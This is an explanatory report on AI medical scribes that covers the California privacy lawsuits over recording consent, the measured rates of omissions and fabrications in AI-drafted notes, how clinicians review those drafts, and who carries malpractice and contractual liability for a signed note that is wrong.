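Saucedo's complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 each, 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. The Sutter plaintiffs argue that every recording is a separate violation, which would raise the total if some patients were recorded more than once. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions. Only the first row uses the Sharp complaint's estimate unchanged, and the other rows are hypothetical.

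| Assumption | Unlawful recordings | Damages at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 patients, one visit each, nobody consented | 100,000 | $500 million |
| The same patients, two visits each | 200,000 | $1 billion |
| One visit each, but 90% of patients had agreed aloud | 10,000 | $50 million |
| No certified class, and 100 patients sue separately | 100 | $500,000 |

A claim under the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act could add $1,000 per patient, or $100 million in the first row, if the court also accepted it.

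Whether a court certifies the class may matter most. If some doctors asked for permission and others didn't, the hospital can argue that a class action is impractical because a court would have to examine each visit separately. The Sutter plaintiffs try to avoid this problem by attacking the lack of any system-wide procedure, which would affect every patient in the same way. A class action would be easier to bring against a hospital that never asked anyone than against one whose doctors sometimes forgot.

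Few such cases are likely to end with a judgment for the full amount. Alston & Bird note that plaintiffs have used the same statutes to extract settlements from hospitals over website trackers. The threat of an enormous award gives a hospital good reason to settle for much less, even when it thinks it would win. Settling can still take years. Patients brought a privacy class action against Kaiser in 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California addressed a proposed settlement in its *Order re Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2025).

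Even a small risk of having to pay the full $5,000 can outweigh the revenue from an AI scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues put the extra revenue at $167 per clinician per month, so one payment would cancel out about 30 months of it. A clinician who records 100 visits a month would make about 3,000 recordings in that time. Hospitals value AI scribes for other reasons too, but on these figures it makes little sense to record patients in California without asking.

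Asking patients for permission to record is a much smaller burden. If it takes 15 seconds, a doctor with 20 visits a day spends five minutes on it. That takes up a noticeable share of the 10 to 20 minutes that regular users probably save, but not enough to make the software useless. The law therefore gives hospitals a much stronger reason to ask properly than to stop recording.

### What hospitals did after the lawsuits

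After Saucedo sued, Sisson asked other San Diego providers about their use of AI scribes. UC San Diego Health said it used Nabla and required written consent every year, plus spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Kaiser said its care teams ask patients and anyone with them for permission. Rady Children's Hospital was running a limited pilot in which clinicians had to obtain consent first. Paradise Valley Hospital said it had no AI scribe, Scripps Health declined to discuss the subject, and two other providers didn't reply.

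None of the providers that answered said it had paused or cut back its use of AI scribes because of the lawsuit. But the survey can't show whether any of them tightened its consent procedure, because nobody had asked about those procedures before the lawsuit. Rady's pilot may have been small for reasons unrelated to the law, and it's unclear why Scripps didn't respond. Sharp hasn't said whether it changed its procedure.

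The wider market kept growing. By September 2026, ten months after the Sharp lawsuit, more than 300 American health systems used Abridge, and the company won its place on the VA contract that same year. Growth might have been faster without the lawsuits, but they haven't deterred most buyers.

Individual clinicians are sometimes more cautious than their employers. Kaiser requires its mental health staff to get consent before recording a session. But several staff members told The Markup that they couldn't tell patients how long Kaiser kept the recordings, where it stored them or who had access, because managers wouldn't share that information (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026). Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland, chose not to use the AI scribe.

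Marcucci-Morris also described pressure to use AI scribes. As a union steward, she represents colleagues under investigation for late documentation, and she said managers often recommend Abridge to them as a way to catch up. She isn't neutral, since she sits on a bargaining committee that was pressing Kaiser on the issue. But if her account is right, some clinicians are using software they distrust because of their workload.

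Consent law may also have little effect on use because clinicians ignore it. According to Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026), a Medscape investigation that June found widespread failures to obtain consent. The article misdates the Sharp lawsuit, so it isn't very reliable, but the allegations against Sharp and Sutter describe the same problem. A doctor who doesn't ask for consent loses no time and records every visit, and the law costs the hospital nothing until a patient learns of the recording from the note and takes legal action.

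### How many patients refuse?

A consent rule directly reduces use only when patients refuse, and there are no good figures on how often they do. None of the providers in Sisson's survey gave a refusal rate, and neither did the news reports on the lawsuits.

In the pilot at Akron Children's Hospital, clinicians had to get a parent's spoken consent before recording. Those who adopted the AI scribe used it for 69.5% of their visits, so parents refused consent in at most 30.5% of those visits. The true figure was probably far lower, because clinicians also skip the AI scribe when a visit is very short or when they forget to switch it on.

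The Akron hospital asked patients for consent to record, though Ohio law didn't require it. If many hospitals in one-party states do the same, patients will be able to refuse almost everywhere, and use will differ little between one-party and all-party states even if refusals are common. A comparison of states would then measure only the extra effect of the legal penalty, not the effect of asking.

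No study has yet directly compared all-party and one-party consent states, but figures from individual health systems suggest that other factors matter more than consent law. At UCLA, in an all-party state, physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. That is between Vanderbilt's 20.1% of visit notes and the University of Wisconsin's 64.2% of eligible notes, both in one-party states. The systems used different products and measured use differently, so this isn't a fair test of consent law. But an all-party rule can't explain the 44-percentage-point gap between the two one-party systems. If 5% of patients refused, a system that would otherwise record 60% of its visits would record 57%.

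All-party consent also did not keep California's large health systems from adopting AI scribes early. According to Paubox, Kaiser and Sutter both announced rollouts of Abridge in 2024, Sutter in March. These organizations are well funded and have legal departments, and many of them are close to the technology industry, so they may have moved quickly in spite of the law. A small practice without a lawyer might react differently to a $5,000 penalty, and surveys of large health systems would miss that reaction.

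Refusals could become more common if patients learn more about what they are agreeing to. Abridge suggests telling patients that a tool will record the conversation to help write the note, and asking if that is okay. Its script doesn't mention an outside company, how long the company keeps the recording or whether it can use the data to improve its product. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that patients should give consent separately from the rest of their paperwork and be able to withdraw it.

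If the Dayton plaintiffs win, hospitals that ask for permission to record may have to say that vendors could use the recordings to improve their products. Some parents who would accept help with a doctor's notes will object to that use. A hospital could avoid having to ask about it by refusing to let the vendor reuse recordings. The lawsuits may therefore reduce vendors' training data more than their customer base.

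## How often are AI-drafted notes wrong, and who catches the errors?

Patients who agree to an AI scribe rely on the clinician to catch its mistakes. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians found that about one draft in 20 contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. It is unclear how many such errors remain in signed notes, because nearly all the research examines drafts.

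### Five kinds of error

The wrong-speaker example in the table comes from the Davis pilot, which Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. The other examples come from *One note in three*, in which Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations.

| Error | What happened at the visit | What appeared in the draft |
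|---|---|---|
| Omission | The doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | Advice on treatment, but no diagnosis |
| Fabrication | The doctor said on the phone that an examination wasn't possible | A physical examination describing a rash |
| Wrong speaker | The doctor mentioned a drug's side effect | The same comment, attributed to the patient |
| Wrong drug | The patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
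| Lost context | The doctor suggested a thumb splint, then immediately chose a different brace | "Thumb spica applied" |

Omissions are usually the most common error. They made up 76% of errors in a 2025 test of five AI scribes led by Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University. For the two products that Biro, Handley and colleagues tested in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, the figures were 54% and 83%. Fox and colleagues put the share at only 23%, but their method probably explains much of the difference. They used AI models to check each suspected error, and it is easier to establish that something in the note was never said than that a missing detail belonged there. The models confirmed 25% of suspected fabrications and only 6% of suspected omissions.

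### Eleven AI scribes against 18 clinicians

In the largest comparison of AI scribes with human note-takers, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

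The raters used a 50-point scale covering ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from fabrication. The clinicians scored higher than the AI scribes on all ten qualities and in all five visits. The largest gap was in a visit about back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points and AI scribes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. The recording of that visit had background noise. The gaps were much smaller for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8), according to epocrates.

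AI scribes did worst on thoroughness, organization and usefulness. They trailed by 0.9 points on freedom from fabrication and 0.7 on freedom from bias, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). In that report, Reddy and colleagues call the deficits "modest in absolute terms."

Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on the scoring scale barely correlated. But random disagreement between raters would tend to hide a difference, and is unlikely to have favored the clinicians in every visit.

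A bigger problem is that the clinicians were writing from a recording, with no patients waiting. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial at an outpatient clinic, raters compared AI drafts with the notes clinicians had written for the same 18 appointments. The AI drafts averaged 37.1 points out of 40, and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The drafts were more thorough but slightly less accurate. Eighteen appointments is a very small sample, but AI scribes may well compare more favorably with the notes busy doctors write in practice.

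### How many drafts contain an error?

Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians at Davis to check some of their own AI drafts in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18%, fabrications in 11.5%, and real information that the software had wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. About a third of the drafts had at least one problem that the physicians thought carried some risk.

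Most of these errors were minor. The physicians judged that 5.3% of drafts contained an error that would pose a serious risk if left uncorrected, such as a wrong medication dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. That figure is probably an underestimate, because physicians couldn't report errors they failed to notice.

Other studies found more serious errors. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reported critical inaccuracies in 6 of 68 AI-generated notes (8.8%) in an orthopedic office. Anderson's test with simulated visits found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm.

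Some error rates look low only because they are calculated per sentence rather than per note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences in which 1.47% contained a fabrication. At that rate, a 50-sentence note would have about 0.7 fabrications on average.

The standard for what counts as an error affects the measured error rate even more. Fox and colleagues had AI models search 565 drafts for errors, then told two models to reject every finding they could defensibly reject. By this standard, 31.3% of drafts had at least one error. For a sample of 115 drafts, they then told one of the same models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. In that sample, the share of drafts with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

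The mistakes counted in the strict figure seem to be real, though neither figure is the true rate. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. The AI scribes had no access to patients' records, so some invented names and dates that a hospital's EHR would have supplied. Without those errors, the strict rate is 24.8%. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have some interest in showing that checking is necessary, but they have published their prompts and findings for others to test.

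Doctors' own notes contain errors too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI scribe vendor Suki, reported fabrications in 31% of AI drafts and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The study probably used a loose standard for fabrication, given that a fifth of physicians' notes met it, but the comparison suggests that AI scribes add errors to records that would have contained some anyway.

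### What doctors change before signing

Doctors correct AI drafts, although some correct very little. At Davis, the typical draft had 9% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of drafts untouched. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average, and another changed 69.3%. A doctor who left a draft untouched may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* They found that 40% of edits involved tests, procedures or other orders, and 27% involved medication. One clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. Doctors evidently caught some dangerous mistakes, but the researchers had no recordings to compare with the notes, so they couldn't tell what the doctors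 had missed.

Reports to the hospital or vendor provide even less information about what doctors miss. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed feedback from UCSF physicians who used Abridge in 50,123 visits. Only 55 of the 470 physicians left written comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467 comments. Medication errors accounted for 18.5% of the safety-related comments. Most doctors probably fix errors without reporting them, so the small number of comments doesn't mean errors are rare.

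There are no good measurements of how long doctors spend reading a draft. *AI in Clinical Practice*, John Lee's April 2026 presentation to a National Academies workshop, describes a physician signing a note in five seconds between patients, but this is an illustration rather than a finding.

A rough calculation suggests that many doctors skim AI-drafted notes. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, told the same workshop that the average progress note there had grown by about 5% to 5,961 characters. That is around 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In the comparison of 3,442 physicians described earlier, AI scribe users spent 4.8 minutes on each note, so a doctor who read every word would have little time left for corrections. These figures come from different groups, however, and doctors can often safely skip familiar text.

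### Why better drafts may get less scrutiny

A doctor with 20 visits a day would see about one serious error a day at Davis's rate. If better software cut the rate to 0.5%, the doctor would see one every two weeks. Reading each draft would take as long as before but would almost never turn up anything important. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that doctors may put less effort into review as they come to rely on AI scribes, according to Healthcare Dive.

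Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes another experiment, in which inaccurate AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 63% to 53%.

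Both experiments tested diagnosis, so they don't show how often doctors miss errors in notes. A doctor checking a note was at the visit, but this helps only if the doctor remembers it, and the Davis physicians typically checked their drafts about four hours later. Memory matters most for catching omissions, because a missing symptom, unlike a false statement, isn't on the screen for the doctor to notice.

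AI scribes also give doctors few clues about where the errors are. Transcriptionists left blanks for inaudible words, but Fox and colleagues found AI scribes filling such gaps with plausible details. In one draft, the software replaced an inaudible patient name with "Gemzar," a chemotherapy drug.

There is no direct evidence yet that doctors review notes less carefully as AI scribes improve. Less editing wouldn't prove it, because better drafts need fewer edits. A hospital could test for this by putting known errors into practice drafts and measuring how many its doctors catch each year.

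### When vendors employed human reviewers

With early AI scribes, people at an outside company typically reviewed the recording, transcript and draft before the physician saw the note, according to Gerke and Simon. Newer versions skip this step and send the draft straight to the physician for review.

Dropping the human reviewers got drafts to doctors while the visit was still fresh in their minds, reduced the number of strangers who heard the patient's conversation, and lowered the vendor's labor costs. But it also made the doctor the first, and often the only, person to check the draft. Hospitals made much the same change when they replaced transcriptionists with front-end speech recognition.

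Vendors don't seem to have published error rates from before and after the change, so it is hard to say how many more errors now reach doctors. Transcriptionists removed about 94% of the errors in the dictated notes that Zhou and colleagues studied. Reviewers of AI drafts may have caught a smaller share, because they also had to judge whether the software had summarized a whole conversation properly.

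Some health systems still pay for human review. In a Massachusetts program, AI drafts the note and a remote human scribe checks and finalizes it (I.M. Matters, 2025). The main outcomes in a study of the program were after-hours work, late notes and billing, which don't show whether the scribes caught more errors.

Software can't yet replace these reviewers. Fox and colleagues report that AI models are fairly good at detecting added or altered content in a note, but little better than chance at detecting omissions. Their best method, which listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones.

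### How many errors get through?

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many clinically significant errors a doctor signs:

uncaught errors = notes × significant error rate × share missed

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 220 days a year writes 4,400 notes. If, for illustration, 2% of the drafts have a significant error and the doctor misses 10% of those, about nine notes a year will be signed with a significant error (4,400 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 8.8).

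The Davis pilot measured an error rate, but no study of AI scribes reports the share of errors that doctors miss. The closest substitute comes from Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes, in which 51% of the clinically significant errors that reached physicians remained after sign-off. One could also assume that doctors miss errors only in the drafts they leave unchanged, which were 14.9% of drafts at Davis.

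| Assumptions | Significant error rate | Share missed | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates illustrative | 2% | 10% | 9 |
| Davis error rate, illustrative share missed | 5.3% | 10% | 23 |
| Davis error rate, errors missed only in untouched drafts | 5.3% | 14.9% | 35 |
| Davis error rate, share missed from dictated notes | 5.3% | 51% | 119 |

The estimate in the last row may be too high because transcriptionists had already removed the most obvious errors. The estimate in the row above assumes that untouched drafts have as many errors as the rest, which is doubtful if doctors leave good drafts alone. It also assumes that doctors catch every serious error in the drafts they edit, which is too optimistic. The range is wide mainly because the share of errors missed is uncertain, so measuring that share would be more useful than counting errors in drafts again.

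Most errors that the doctor misses won't hurt anyone, because a pharmacist, a colleague or the patient may notice them in time. Some would also have occurred without an AI scribe, so the harm the software causes depends on how many errors the doctor's own notes would have contained.

Weaker review could also cancel out the benefit of better software. Under the same formula, if the error rate fell from 2% to 1% but doctors missed 20% of errors instead of 10%, they would still sign off on about nine uncorrected errors a year.

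### How a signed error spreads

Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

If a doctor signed that note, the next clinician might renew the prescription and copy the instruction into another note. Such copying is routine, and Fox and colleagues cite a study of hospital records that found 54% to 78% duplication between successive notes. An AI tool asked to summarize the patient's history would then find what Lee calls "laundered history," several notes that agree with one another but all come from the same mistake.

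An error can also spread through billing. If a draft wrongly lists diabetes as a patient's diagnosis, staff may bill for it, and the billing code could put the patient on a diabetes registry and count towards the hospital's quality scores. Correcting the note won't necessarily correct the bill, the registry or the scores.

Omissions spread less visibly. In an example from *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), a note leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, so the next clinician doesn't know it came up. Sorin and Klang want researchers to track errors from the visit into later notes, referrals and AI summaries. Until someone does, it is unclear how often an AI scribe's error reaches another record or changes a patient's care.

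### Did error rates change what hospitals bought?

No hospital is known to have paused or dropped an AI scribe because of a published error rate. Davis found serious errors in 5.3% of drafts, then planned a wider rollout with continued monitoring. VA researchers led the *Annals* study, and the VA still awarded its large contract for AI scribes the same year. Both decisions may have been reasonable, since both organizations expect clinicians to correct the drafts.

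Hospitals also can't easily use published studies to switch to a more accurate product, because most studies don't name the products they tested. Contractual limits prevented Reddy and colleagues from reporting results for individual vendors, and Fox and colleagues call their products A, B and C. One exception is *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, which reports a trial with 18 emergency physicians in which DAX scored 39 for note quality and Abridge scored 36.5. Few hospitals would change vendors over such a small difference in such a small trial.

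Ontario is the clearest case of a buyer learning about errors from an official audit. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. The tests used two simulated visits, and all 20 scribes made at least one error. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine fabricated information, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed key details. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) gives a lower figure of 30% for incomplete documentation or omissions, possibly because it uses a narrower category.

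When Ontario chose the products, accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score and a presence in the province for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. The auditor recommended minimum accuracy scores and a control that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Ontario's purchasing agency agreed to look into making this confirmation compulsory but defended the weight it gave accuracy.

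Canadian doctors replied that the tests were out of date and didn't account for doctors' review of the notes. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, said in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) that the tests dated from 2024 and that the models had improved a lot since. That is probably true, but Fox and colleagues still found plenty of errors in drafts they collected mostly in August 2026. The objection about review is harder to assess because it depends on the share of errors that doctors miss.

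Error rates might affect purchasing decisions more if buyers had to ask for them. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England tells organizations adopting an AI scribe to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing their own notes. But NHS England doesn't set a standard for measuring the rate, so a vendor with a lenient test could look better than a competitor with a more accurate product.

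## Who pays when a signed note is wrong?

If a wrong note harms a patient, the clinician who signed it will usually be the first to face a claim. A hospital that employs the clinician will often have to pay too, and the vendor's contract may limit what either can recover from the vendor. No malpractice case over an AI scribe had become public by early December 2026, so older law on medical records is the best guide to how a court would decide one.

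### One missing drug

Suppose a patient tells her family doctor that another clinic has started her on warfarin, a blood thinner. The AI scribe leaves the drug out of the draft, and the doctor signs it. Three weeks later, a clinician at an urgent care center sees no blood thinner in the note and prescribes an antibiotic that makes warfarin much stronger. The patient bleeds internally and spends two weeks in the hospital.

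The family doctor owed the patient a duty of care that extends to the note. American courts have held that physicians must prepare competent medical records, according to Unutzer in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*. The patient therefore has a claim even if the doctor examined and treated her properly.

Breach is harder to prove, because even reasonable doctors sometimes miss things. The patient's lawyer would try to show that the doctor barely read the draft. For example, the EHR might show that the doctor signed it eight seconds after opening it. The doctor might point to a ticked box confirming review, but lawyers increasingly see a one-click confirmation as weak evidence of a real review, according to *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026).

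The doctor could also argue that most doctors skim their notes. Following normal practice is a strong defense in some states, but in others the jury may decide that the practice itself is careless. Either way, the patient's expert could cite malpractice insurers' guidance, which tells doctors to review every AI-drafted note.

Causation depends on whether the urgent care clinician relied on the note. If that clinician never opened it, the omission made no difference and the claim against the family doctor fails. If the clinician did rely on it, the family doctor can still argue that anyone prescribing an antibiotic should ask what else the patient takes. Even if that's true, a foreseeable second mistake doesn't normally excuse the first, and doctors write notes partly so that other clinicians can rely on them. A jury could blame both and divide the damages between them. Unutzer cites cases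 in which a faulty record led to surgery that was unnecessary or on the wrong part of the body, and courts accepted that the record could be a cause of the harm.

All of these steps have to go wrong together, so Unutzer considers the risk from any single note low. The risk is higher where patients see a different clinician each time, because those clinicians rely more on the record.

### What the signature adds

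The doctor's signature makes it hard to blame the software. Medicare can refuse to pay for a visit if the treating clinician hasn't signed the note. This is a payment rule, so it doesn't define how carefully a doctor must read the note or give patients a right to sue. But because of it, a named person has vouched for nearly every note.

Shryock reports that some legal commentators also apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which holds the physician in charge responsible for errors that the physician could have caught. The doctrine originally made surgeons liable for their assistants' mistakes in the operating room, and many courts have since narrowed or abandoned it. The warfarin patient wouldn't need it, because she is complaining about the doctor's own careless reading.

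Sarah Matt, a physician quoted by Shryock, says many clinicians had no say in whether their employer adopted an AI scribe. But in her view, a doctor who signs a note is responsible for it, whether a resident, a nurse practitioner or AI wrote it. Several state medical boards and legislatures have made this responsibility explicit, and others are moving to do so, according to Medical Economics (2026).

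### Claims against the hospital

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, but if the family doctor is an independent contractor, the patient usually has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own.

The patient could also accuse the hospital of negligence in choosing, testing or supervising the software. A hospital would be in a weak position if it found serious errors in its pilot and did nothing about them, and it might be if its schedule left doctors no time to read the notes. UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it, according to Shryock. A lawyer could argue that a careful hospital would have one, although that argument would be difficult to make if few other hospitals do.

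The hospital or its insurer often pays for an employed doctor's mistake. The mistake can still hurt the doctor's career, because a malpractice payment made on a doctor's behalf is reported to a federal database that hospitals check before letting a doctor practice there.

### Claims against the vendor

To win a product liability claim, the patient would have to prove that the AI scribe had a defective design or came without adequate warnings. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A claim about warnings would also be weak, since vendors tell customers in writing that drafts contain errors.

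A claim about design is more promising. The patient could argue that a safer AI scribe would have compared the draft with the transcript and flagged the missing drug. But according to Healthcare Dive, an AI scribe can produce a different note each time it processes the same visit, so her expert might not be able to reproduce the omission. The vendor would also argue that the doctor was supposed to catch the omission.

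*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. AI scribe contracts contain similar language. The case comes from one state and concerns a different kind of tool, but it suggests that a vendor can benefit from such a clause even when the person suing never agreed to it.

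*Winters v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit, may test how far product liability applies to generative AI. The plaintiff alleges that health guidance from ChatGPT contributed to a near-fatal emergency, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. A win for the plaintiff would help the warfarin patient only a little, because ChatGPT gave its guidance directly to the user, whereas a doctor reviews an AI scribe's draft before anyone acts on it.

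### What vendors' contracts say

Vendors protect themselves with disclaimers of reliable accuracy, caps on how much they will pay, and indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover another's losses. Under its terms for clinicians, last updated in November 2025, Abridge provides the service "as is" and promises only professional service and software that broadly matches its documentation. In its DAX Copilot agreement, Nuance (2023) calls the underlying technology "inherently inaccurate." Heidi Health also warns in its British terms (*Heidi Terms of Use*, 2026) that drafts may be wrong or incomplete.

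| Vendor | Who has to find errors | What the customer agrees to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Abridge | The clinician, using professional judgment | Other people's claims that arise from the clinician breaking the terms |
| Heidi Health | The user, including by manual review | The vendor's losses if the user breaks the terms, including from patients' claims |
| Nuance | The customer and its users, as their "sole responsibility" | Most claims that the customer's own users bring against Nuance |

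Other vendors have similar terms. Microsoft, which owns Nuance, requires customers trying its Dragon Copilot scribe to have an authorized clinician review all output and take clinical responsibility by signing the note. Under Heidi Health's *Scribe Usage Policy*, users remain responsible even when Heidi supplies tools to help them check a draft.

The caps are low compared with the cost of a serious injury. Abridge limits its total liability to $1,000 or the previous 12 months' payments, whichever is greater. Heidi's limit is the fees due for the year. If a small practice pays $200 a month for an AI scribe and has to pay the warfarin patient $500,000, a cap of 12 months' fees would let it recover at most $2,400 from the vendor, or about 0.5% of its loss. Legal fees alone could exceed that, as an adviser warned in Healio (2024). Heidi also has a free version, for which the cap would be zero.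 Both companies' caps apply only as far as the law permits.

These clauses bind the customer but generally not the patient, who never agreed to them. She can sue the vendor for the full amount. But Heidi's terms require users to check drafts, so a doctor who signed without reading has arguably broken them and may have to reimburse Heidi for the patient's claim.

Abridge's indemnity could also apply to the privacy lawsuits. Its terms make the clinician "solely responsible" for obtaining the patient's consent to recording. If a clinician forgets to ask and the patient sues Abridge, the terms appear to make the clinician pay for Abridge's defense. Abridge might be reluctant to enforce this against its customers, but clinicians who click "accept" may not realize they have agreed to it.

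Time limits can also leave the customer with the loss. Abridge requires users to bring any claim against it within a year of the claim arising. Patients in many states have two years or more to sue for malpractice. If a court decided that the doctor's claim arose when Abridge delivered the faulty draft, the claim could expire before the doctor learned of the injury.

These are standard terms, and a large health system can negotiate better ones. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that the contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often that happens. Abridge says its clinician terms still apply to a clinician's use even if the hospital has its own agreement.

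Lawyers' advice to buyers suggests that vendors tend to start with contracts that limit their own liability. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* advises health systems to ask for liability caps that reflect the clinical risk instead of standard software terms. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends strong indemnities because AI errors can lead to missed diagnoses and inappropriate care. Lawyers quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Aaron Maguregui and Jennifer Hennessy Assess HIPAA Risks of AI Scribes* (2025) had seen AI scribe contracts that essentially eliminated the vendor's liability.

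Even a generous indemnity is worth little if the vendor can't pay. A young company may depend on its insurance to cover a claim, but Fenwick's *Indemnifying AI Output* warns that a vendor's policy may exclude AI-specific risks such as hallucination. The vendor may also have gone out of business by the time the patient sues.

### Why there are no known malpractice cases yet

In September 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Shryock's late October article still used a hypothetical case to illustrate the danger. In November, Bettelheim used the heart-screening case from Alabama as an example of litigation over medical algorithms.

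This is weak evidence that AI scribes are safe, mainly because malpractice cases are slow. Vanderbilt gave its clinicians an AI scribe in January 2025. A patient injured there or elsewhere that summer could often wait until the summer of 2027 to sue, and a trial might come years later. In the Alabama insulin case, the jury reached its verdict in December 2012, almost five years after the doctor dictated the summary.

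Many cases will also end without publicity because hospitals and insurers often settle before trial, and settlements commonly require the patient to keep quiet. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Healthcare Dive that the lack of public cases "doesn't mean there are zero."

Other cases may involve an AI scribe without anyone noticing. A signed note that omits a drug looks the same whether the software or the doctor left the drug out, and the patient's lawyer might just call it a careless record. If the hospital has deleted the audio and the draft, there may be no way to tell who or what caused the omission. Gerke and Simon make a similar point about patient care, warning that once a recording is gone, doctors may have only their memory to help them find errors.

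Privacy lawsuits were filed much sooner because they don't require an injury. Saucedo sued Sharp four months after the visit. The difference in timing is therefore weak evidence of whether AI scribes do more harm to privacy than to health.

The lack of cases is some evidence that AI scribes have not often caused obvious, severe injuries. Clinicians have used them in many millions of visits, and if such injuries were common, at least one would probably have made the news. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of online discussions, found plenty of worry about possible harm but no independently verified case. Injuries that are occasional or slow to appear could easily remain hidden.

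### What malpractice insurers tell doctors

Malpractice insurers have a financial interest in whether AI scribes cause injuries, and several have published advice on how to use them. In the most detailed, *Using AI medical scribes*, the Texas Medical Liability Trust tells doctors to get patients' consent, train staff, set aside time each day to review notes, and turn on any EHR prompts to confirm drugs, doses and allergies.

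TMLT also passes on guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which holds physicians fully responsible for their records however they produce them, and it discourages automatic signatures. It is more worried about AI scribes that suggest diagnoses or tests. TMLT warns that if a doctor follows a wrong suggestion, the resulting claim may be hard to defend.

Other insurers focus on contracts and responsibility. MedPro Group tells healthcare organizations to look for indemnity clauses that shift liability onto them. Curi (2024) tells practices to expect that "humans are liable for negative outcomes." In *AI Scribes Pose Liability Risks*, MICA urges practices to understand the risks before deciding to use the software.

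An insurer that expected many claims over AI-drafted notes could exclude the notes from its policies, charge more to doctors who use them, or ask about them at renewal. In its guidance, TMLT mentions no exclusion or surcharge, describes the benefits of AI scribes as significant, and tells doctors to contact their insurer with any concerns about AI. This suggests that TMLT considers the risk manageable, but the guidance is a poor predictor of premiums because insurers usually base those on past claims, and there may not yet be enough claims involving AI scribes to affect them.

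If a doctor with 20 visits a day spent one more minute checking each note to follow their insurer's advice, the extra review would use up the 10 to 20 minutes a day that regular users probably save. Doctors therefore have a strong reason to keep skimming notes, even though a lawyer could later use that advice against them.

### When the note supports too high a bill

A wrong note can also cost an insurer money without hurting the patient. Suppose a draft says the doctor considered changing a heart drug when the doctor only renewed the prescription. The visit now looks more complex, and the hospital bills Medicare at a higher level. UTHealth Houston lists notes that overstate decision-making or record examinations that never took place among the main compliance risks of AI scribes, and reminds clinicians that the billing provider remains responsible.

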